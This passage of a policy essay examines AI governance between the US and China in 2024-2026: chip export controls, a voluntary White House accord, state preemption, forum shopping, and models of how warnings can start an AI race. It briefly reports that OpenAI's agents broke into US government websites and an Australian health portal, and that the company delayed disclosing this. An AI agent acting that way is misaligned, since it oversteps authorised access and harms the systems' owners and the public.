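The controls had been in force for over a year and a half when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Two years later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

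After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the phrase does not mean the two sides agreed to discuss systems that outperform every expert.

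The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not reach a formal agreement on AI itself, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The remote-access rule came out in mid-November, days before the two presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen. Rhodium calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. China threatened countermeasures within a day or so, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

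The presidents met anyway, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

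These events show that export controls and talks can coexist, but not that the controls helped. Both governments published the September announcements after more than a year in which Washington had loosened parts of its policy. The November meeting came straight after a major tightening and produced no published text on guardrails. Taken alone, this comparison slightly favours the provocation argument. But two meetings are very little evidence, and in September the governments only promised more communication, which would have been easier to agree on than guardrails whatever had happened to the chip rules.

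Neither meeting limited anyone's AI development. The hardest questions, whether China would accept such a limit and what it would want in return, have therefore hardly been tested in public.

### Arms control between rivals

Cold War governments reached agreements while putting far more pressure on each other. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. During that period, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, limited long-range missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, and agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

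The 2026 incident channel most resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they exchanged messages. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit any weapon. The first limits on long-range missile launchers came nine years after the hotline, and AI negotiators will probably have far less time than that.

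The 1987 treaty is the closest parallel to Amodei's approach. In 1979, NATO announced that it would put new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, and at the same time offered to negotiate limits on both. When the first American missiles arrived in West Germany in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. The talks resumed in 1985, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles in this class and to let inspectors check.

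Supporters of pressure can point out that the United States traded missiles it had already deployed for a larger number of Soviet ones. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, had his own reasons for wanting to reduce military competition, so the missiles don't fully explain the treaty. The years between the walkout and the treaty were also dangerous. The case fits the bargaining example well, since NATO said from the start what it wanted in return for limiting its missiles.

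A country can apparently accept second place for a time if it gets something valuable in return. In a 1922 treaty, Japan agreed to keep three tons of large warships for every five that the United States and Britain each had, and those countries agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. This history supports Goldstein and Salib's emphasis on the word "permanently". For AI, a deal that lasted 12 years might be long enough.

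These precedents answer the objection about hostility better than the objection about supply. The Soviet Union could build missiles without Western exports, so CoCom did not remove anything the missile treaties relied on. An AI treaty, however, would probably involve counting chips, and export controls give China a reason to replace the chips that outsiders can count most easily.

### Telling leverage from provocation

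The most direct test would be for the United States to offer to license a stated number of chips in exchange for a stated limit on training, with inspections of both. If Chinese negotiators argued about the numbers, the controls would be giving them a reason to bargain. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might distrust the offer or might not want a limit whatever it was offered. American negotiators could then propose the same limit with a different reward, such as lower tariffs, to see whether chips were the obstacle.

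China's reaction to looser chip controls is as informative as its reaction to tighter ones. If its government lets companies buy H200s freely and spends less on domestic chips, the controls were probably driving much of its push for self-reliance. If it discourages those purchases and keeps up its spending, the controls probably harm the chances of a future treaty less than their critics fear.

How China retaliates would also be informative. Trade restrictions would hurt the United States but might leave cooperation on safety intact. If China instead stopped answering the incident channel, or withdrew from the AI dialogue and gave the chip rule as its reason, that would be fairly direct evidence that the rule was interfering with cooperation. Sending engineers to talks who can discuss how to inspect a data centre would be a better sign than another promise to keep AI under human control.

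Early reactions can still mislead. In December 1983, it was reasonable to conclude that NATO's missiles had ruined the chance of an agreement, but the treaty was signed four years later. Researchers will understand the Chinese side much better if archives open, but the decisions about chips will come long before that. In the meantime, the United States can make its controls less likely to provoke China by saying publicly which ones it would relax and what China would have to do first. This would also make the controls more likely to work as leverage, because China would have an offer to respond to.

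## When a weaker rule takes the place of a stronger one

Many AI safety measures start in a weak form, such as a promise, a declaration or a law with few duties. People who wanted something stronger must decide whether to welcome the weaker version. Crowding out happens when a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one or the chance of getting it. The stepping-stone effect is the opposite: the weak measure builds a practice that the strong one later requires. A company that already publishes its safety tests has less reason to fight a law requiring it to, and legislators can see what worked.

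Some voluntary AI commitments have probably already led to binding rules. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and three months later Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish safety policies, which California's SB 53 now requires of large developers. Nobody can prove that the promises caused the rules, but in both cases companies had already agreed to something similar. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the safety review he introduced 17 months later was voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

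A weak measure can be worth having even if it makes a stronger one less likely. Suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing, and a voluntary promise gives a tenth of the protection that the law would. The earlier formula for a long shot, (p − q)/(1 − q), gives the break-even point if p is the law's chance without the promise and q is the promise's share of the law's protection. The promise does more harm than good only if it cuts the law's chance to below about 33%.

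Delay can also cancel the benefit of the companies' promise. Suppose the law is certain to pass in two years, and until then the promise gives a tenth of its protection. That is worth about ten weeks of the law. If the promise delays the law by even three months, people are worse off than if the companies had promised nothing. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. People who expect superintelligence within a few years should worry more about the law being delayed than about it being defeated.

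### Experiments on crowding out

The most relevant experiments come from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can avoid strict rules by adopting modest ones themselves. The participants were voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from the conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

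That last result is awkward for AI safety. A promise that covers every developer is better for safety because careful companies don't lose ground to careless ones, but it is also the kind most likely to persuade people that no law is necessary.

In 2019, three behavioural scientists published six experiments on a different weak measure, a "nudge" that signed households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. The researchers asked participants whether they would introduce a carbon tax, and varied whether the nudge was also available or came up first. Some experiments used pensions instead, with automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge and a larger social security tax as the strong measure.

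| Participants in the experiment | Strong measure | Nudge | Support for the strong measure without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | Carbon tax | Energy | 70% | 55% |
| 802 members of the public | Carbon tax | Energy | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax | Pension | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 members of the public | Carbon tax | Energy | 61% | 43% |
| | Social security tax | Pension | 59% | 41% |
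| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Energy | 76% | 59% |
| | Social security tax | Pension | 64% | 54% |

Chance could explain both the drop in the last row and the falls of about eight points in another experiment, with 800 people. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly small. But it was enough to turn a majority for the carbon tax into a minority among the 1,208 members of the public. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, even though just over half of them had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

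Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so people who want both measures lose little by arguing for the stronger one first. The pension nudge also had no effect on support for a carbon tax, which suggests that a weak measure reduces support for a strong one only when people think both deal with the same problem.

The last experiment tested a remedy. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Explaining how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax to 72% and hardly changed support for the nudge. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

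These results probably apply only partly to AI. A carbon tax takes money from respondents, so they have a reason to believe that a free alternative is enough. AI companies would bear most of the direct cost of a safety law, so voters have less need for an excuse to reject it. Politicians who want to avoid a fight with the industry do need one, which makes the results for officials in Malhotra and colleagues' study more relevant than those for voters. Both sets of experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had read about a policy. A bill can take a year to pass, and new accidents could revive support for it in the meantime.

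Another pair of studies, also from 2019, found that when companies announced they were adopting a practice such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for making it compulsory could rise, depending on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement makes people think the issue needs regulation. If so, adopting a specific practice may build support for a law requiring it, whereas a general promise to behave well might make a law look unnecessary.

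### Company promises and American law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not hack other systems.
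2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). They committed to the controls whether or not that happened. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

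Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord takes the place of law. He objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without saying what they would be, and Trump suggested a ten-person oversight committee but gave it no members, timetable or powers. The timing also troubles Görgen, because in the two weeks before the signing, people learned that OpenAI's agents had entered two US government websites and Australia's public health portal. The president then gave companies that had failed to contain their own systems his approval to police themselves.

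*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei telling reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the job done. In the nudge experiments, support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Amodei was giving the public that kind of information about the accord, and Sacks was implying that it was enough. Whether politicians believe Amodei or Sacks may therefore matter more than the accord's wording.

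Amodei was also working on a law at the time. Görgen reports that on the day before the signing, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. In November Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as "steps which we hope to formalize over time". These measures include the embedded evaluators that his proposed law would require.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff this role. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI and each group agree on limits to what the group examines. OpenAI can also remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

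Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government, which can punish the bank. A company that invited its evaluators in can presumably stop inviting them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal oversight that is closer to bank examination. Independent examiners inside AI companies would check the companies' compliance with government safety standards, and there would be real penalties for hiding known risks.

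The evaluators seem more likely than the accord to lead to a law, because they are testing a job that a law could create. They are learning which documents they need to see and how to report a problem without revealing trade secrets. But this arrangement could still hold back a law if the companies hire most of the people a public inspectorate would need. METR already works at both companies, so a new agency may struggle to find equally experienced staff.

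Other companies are also asking for laws. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft said governments should build on practices already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. This is the stepping-stone argument, made by a company that would have to obey the law, though large companies can also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones.

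Keeping that authority may be difficult. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards that others use to assess the providers' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. If Congress later writes that body's standards into law unchanged, the voluntary stage will have made a law more likely but also weaker.

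Opinions of the accord differ less than the argument over it might suggest. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left some questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The American nuclear industry's institute also needed such backing.

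So far there is little sign that the accord has displaced a law in Congress, since proposals kept coming in the ten weeks after it. It probably didn't displace much at the White House either, because Trump was already resisting new safety rules. But it gave the administration something to sign when the public was unusually alarmed. Without it, that pressure might have produced a law or nothing at all. A better test will be whether opponents cite the accord as a reason to reject a serious bill when one reaches a vote.

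### State laws and federal preemption

Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, is the clearest way for a weak rule to replace a stronger one, especially if the federal government overrides state laws and puts little in their place. A weak promise leaves legislators free to pass a strong law later, but preemption can take that freedom away.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Common Dreams reported that Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill that September for a temporary moratorium on state AI laws. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

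The White House then proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July 2026. In November, California was still implementing its frontier AI law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices would influence AI governance across the United States and abroad.

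Supporters of state laws have to consider whether each new bill makes federal preemption more likely. Companies dislike following 50 sets of rules, so more state laws give them a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single set. But the companies may have to accept a real federal standard in exchange.

Both happened with car pollution. California set the first American limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s, and other states began to consider their own. Carmakers had opposed national limits, but they preferred one national standard to many different ones. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own, but let California go further. Congress set much tougher federal limits in 1970 and later allowed other states to adopt California's.

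The case suggests that the terms on which Congress overrides state laws matter more than the number of state bills. A federal law can either allow states to set stricter rules or forbid them from doing so. The California exception let one large state keep trying out rules stricter than the federal standard. An AI law could similarly let one or two states require more testing than the federal government does.

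A state's car rule directly covers only the cars sold there, but most leading American AI companies are based in California or do a lot of business there, so California's law already reaches them. Replacing it with an equally strict federal law would therefore add less protection than the same step did for cars. A weak federal law that overrode it could easily leave the country worse off.

The federal government can do some things that a state cannot, such as testing models against classified information about weapons and negotiating with China. Supporters of state laws could reasonably give up some of those laws in return for a federal testing agency with enough staff and the power to block a model's release. Giving them up for a promise that Congress will write standards later would be a poor trade, because companies would have much less reason to support those standards once the state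 laws were gone.

Many weak state bills may be the worst combination. They would create a lot of paperwork for companies and give them a good argument for federal preemption, but contain few protections worth trading in negotiations over a federal law. If a few states passed nearly identical strong laws instead, Congress would have less reason to object to a patchwork and would have a ready model for a national standard.

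### Choosing the forum that asks least

When a government can choose among several forums, it can also displace a strong international rule by taking the subject to the forum where it expects the weakest one. Political scientists call this forum shopping. Other governments that need its signature then have to follow it there or lower their demands. When they later ask for more, it can point to what it has already signed.

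In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether the world should govern AI through one central body or many separate ones. They thought a central body would have more political power, cost less to take part in and leave less room for forum shopping. But they also thought it would probably be slow, and that it may have to ask little of its members if it tries to include everyone. They concluded that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than many separate ones.

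In 2024, Huw Roberts and three co-authors were more sceptical of a new central body, arguing that rivalry between states and the poor record of existing institutions made a powerful one unlikely. They preferred to strengthen and coordinate existing bodies, which is more achievable but leaves governments with plenty of forums to choose from.

The United States has recently favoured less demanding international agreements on AI. Britain's first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, produced a declaration that focused heavily on safety and had 28 signatories. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that fitted the Trump administration's position, according to MeriTalk. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI". In September the United States hosted a G20 meeting in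 North Carolina, where members produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a text on industrial growth and small businesses published by the G20 Research Group.

China has put more emphasis on the United Nations, and in 2025 it proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can bind a government. China can therefore support the widest forum without accepting any limit on its own developers, and the United States can do much the same by supporting voluntary measures. Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (July 2026) described the two countries as moving further apart.

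These choices don't prove that the weak forums crowded out a strong one. The United States would probably have weakened a text in any forum it joined, and no binding treaty on frontier AI was open for signature elsewhere. Crowding out would be easier to identify if a government left serious negotiations on limits and cited a softer declaration as its reason.

Governments can also choose a forum to get a stronger rule. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban landmines made little progress in UN weapons talks that required consensus. They moved to separate negotiations led by Canada and agreed on a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. A landmine ban can save many lives without them, but a limit on frontier AI needs the United States and China, which build most of it.

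The international network of AI safety institutes avoids some of this problem because it does technical work. Government institutes from about ten members, including the United States and Britain, launched it in 2024 and have tested AI models together. A future treaty would need the same skills, so the network could help lead to one. But China was not among the founders, and tests designed without China will be harder to use in an agreement that includes it.

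Britain will soon try to combine a wide membership with more serious content. In November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible choice in that both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so the least willing member can weaken the text.

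Human oversight will probably be the easiest of the four subjects to agree on, because China and the United States both already say that people should stay in control of AI. An agreement limited to that would add very little. Disclosure and independent checks would require governments and companies to take steps that others could observe, and they are the parts most worth defending if Britain has to give something up.

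The Compact may also delay British law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. His argument is reasonable, because Britain cannot control foreign developers on its own. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could affect a leading developer. Waiting for the Compact also gives every other G20 member some influence over when Britain legislates. Burnham could reduce this risk by publishing a draft bill now and setting a date to introduce it, whatever the G20 decides.

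Companies also have several forums to choose from. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations had taken two months. Those four companies had already signed the White House accord in September. Each new promise may be harmless, but a company that has made several can answer a complaint by pointing to one it has kept.

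### Telling a stepping stone from a substitute

An expiry date is one of the more useful signs, because it forces people to reconsider a weak measure. In 1964, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette companies to put strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced that order in 1965 with a milder warning on packets only, and barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. When that protection was about to end, regulators proposed new restrictions, and in 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The expiry date was not the only cause, since evidence against smoking had also grown by then, but without it the industry would have had much less reason to negotiate.

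A federal law that preempts state AI laws needs to expire early. One that lapsed after ten years would protect companies from state rules throughout the period in which many researchers expect superintelligence. A limit of one or two years would give Congress time to write a federal standard, and state laws would return if Congress failed to write one.

Public reporting also helps, because legislators can use a voluntary scheme's findings. Under the White House accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. OpenAI's recent conduct shows why reporting to the board may not be enough. According to Görgen, the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the Australian health portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted this one. Evaluators who can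 publish their own findings are more useful to a future regulator, provided companies do not redact or delay the most important ones.

A clear link to later law is also a good sign. The companies that made commitments to Biden in 2023 treated law as the expected next step, intending the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The 2026 signatories wrote only that a law "may make sense" over time, and they set no date or condition for deciding. They could have named an event that would trigger legislation, such as a second serious intrusion by an AI agent or an auditor's finding that a company had ignored its own controls.

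If companies write the voluntary standard and a later law copies it, they have chosen their own rules, which may be too lenient. Regulators can guard against this by publishing their own minimum requirements before the voluntary scheme ends and by asking evaluators which dangers the current tests miss.

The most direct evidence is how the accord's signatories respond when someone proposes a stronger rule. A company that supports a bill with penalties, and keeps supporting it after its lobbyists have seen the details, is using its promise as a step toward binding rules. A company that praises regulation in general but opposes every particular bill is probably using its promise as a substitute for such rules. Researchers could start recording each signatory's positions before the next serious bill appears.

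## How warnings about AI can start or speed up a race

Anyone who wants a safety law, a treaty or a pause first has to persuade other people that advanced AI is dangerous. The usual argument is that AI could become powerful enough to escape human control. But a technology that powerful might also let its owner defeat every rival, so the same argument can persuade a government or a company to try to build it first. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to compete for them, brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating those companies.

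Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic mentioned "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. This is poor evidence that the company uses warnings as a sales tactic, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. The effect of warnings on governments is a bigger worry, because governments can spend more than companies and can start wars.

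### From a warning to a race

A warning can lead to a race between countries in five steps:

1. Someone warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone.
2. Officials who had paid little attention to AI conclude that it could also decide which country dominates the others.
3. They start to treat it as a matter of national security. This brings in defence ministries, intelligence agencies and military contractors, whose usual response to a rival's weapon is to build a better one.
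4. The rival government sees the spending and the speeches, cannot tell whether they are defensive, and spends more itself.
5. Each side takes the other's response as proof that the race is real, and drops precautions that take time.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

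American policy after 2022 fits the early steps fairly well. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made many people worry about losing control of AI, had discussed sudden arrival and lasting dominance. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended racing to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

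The evidence that China responded by racing is much weaker. Its main national plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. But American race talk may already have undercut people in China who want safety rules. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the new US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made their work very hard.

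Officials may also dismiss a warning as science fiction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that such disbelief leads governments to underestimate the danger of uncontrolled AI but may make war less likely. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. A convincing warning removes that protection, even if the person giving the warning wants only a treaty.

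The atomic bomb is the best-known precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and hinting that Germany was interested. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) attributes the American decision to build a bomb partly to fear of a German one. Germany never came close to building one, and American investigators had strong evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the American project continued.

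Secrecy did not prevent the next race either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. But this history is weak evidence about warnings meant to produce restraint, because Einstein asked the United States in his letter to speed up its research.

### Did concern about AI risk create the leading companies?

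Some people say that AI safety advocates started the race they now want to stop, because their warnings inspired the founders of the leading companies. There is good evidence that the founders were worried. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was the risk this century that concerned him most. DeepMind found an important early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start Anthropic.

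In 2023, Altman also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed giving a critic this credit, but he was in a position to know whether it was true.

It is much harder to show that the warnings made frontier AI arrive sooner. The founders had other motives, including scientific ambition and money. By 2012, a method called deep learning had produced striking results in image recognition, and Google and Facebook were soon hiring its leading researchers. Google staff invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Large companies would therefore probably have built such models without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. But ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made Google hurry to release its own chatbot, so OpenAI probably did speed up development, though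 nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Fear of AI was also only part of the founders' reasoning. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might campaign against it, but has a reason to start a company if they also think that AI is inevitable and that the wrong people are ahead.

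Altman soon used a similar argument with the government. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

### Why knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of races like these. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

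In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

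Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. For n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, it is

s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so both take every precaution. A team that cut its safety slightly from this level would be a little more likely to win, but the added risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway would exactly offset that gain.

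Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Here the safety level is x/2, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To be sure of winning, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again capped at 1. Public information makes close races dangerous but can help when one team is far ahead. If the leader had a capability of 1.8 and knew its rival had only 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win.

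The table gives the chance of disaster in both examples, then the average chance over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas. The value of µ is 2 in every row.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has 1.5, B has 1.2, e = 1 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| A has 1.8, B has 0.5, e = 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average for two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
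| Average for two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Average for three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

A warning could change several of these numbers. If it persuades a third team to enter, the race becomes more dangerous regardless of what the teams know. If it presents a rival's victory as a national catastrophe, it raises e. If a company announces that it is very close to superintelligence, its competitors learn how far they have to go, and they may respond by cutting corners.

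The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so this may not count against the openness that most AI treaties would require. Treaty inspectors reveal information so that each side can hold the other to a limit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of a warning, because its teams already know exactly how much danger each shortcut creates. Real developers may underestimate that danger, so a warning could make them more careful for purely selfish reasons. The model can't show that a warning starts a race either, because all the teams already believe the prize is worth winning.

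### When regulation helps a race and when it only slows it

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models many developers who compete and copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Safe developers bear extra costs and work at normal speed. Unsafe ones work s times as fast (s now stands for speed) but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers can earn a little in every round of the race, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

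If the prize is close, it matters far more than the earnings along the way, and the results are easy to work out. Two safe developers share the prize, so each gets 0.5. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast, so the average reward for each, adjusted for speed, is s(1 − p)/2. Everyone does better if everyone is safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. Safe behaviour spreads only if it pays better on average against both kinds of opponent, which requires

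p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone. In it, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but developers drift towards acting unsafely. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the zone runs from a 33% chance of a setback to 78%. The table shows one case inside the zone and one on each side.

| Chance of a setback | Reward if both are safe | Reward if both are unsafe | Reward for being unsafe against a safe rival | Effect of making everyone be safe |
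|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Makes developers worse off |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Makes them better off |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Little, since most are already safe |

Regulation therefore helps in the middle row, but in the top row it slows a race that was safe enough for the competitors to gain from speed. The dilemma zone grows as more developers join, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will be unsafe and win.

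Developers' behavior also depends on how far away the prize is. In the model's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round brings in 4 of ordinary income. A prize 100 rounds away adds 100 per round, so developers rush for it. If it is a million rounds away, it adds only 0.01 per round, and most developers behave safely to protect their ordinary income. When the risk is low and the prize is distant, the model implies that developers should be encouraged to take more risks.

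This suggests that warnings can also do harm by wrongly announcing that superintelligence is a few years away, because developers who believe them may start rushing to build it. But if the announcement is correct, well-informed developers are probably rushing already, and regulators need to know that it is close.

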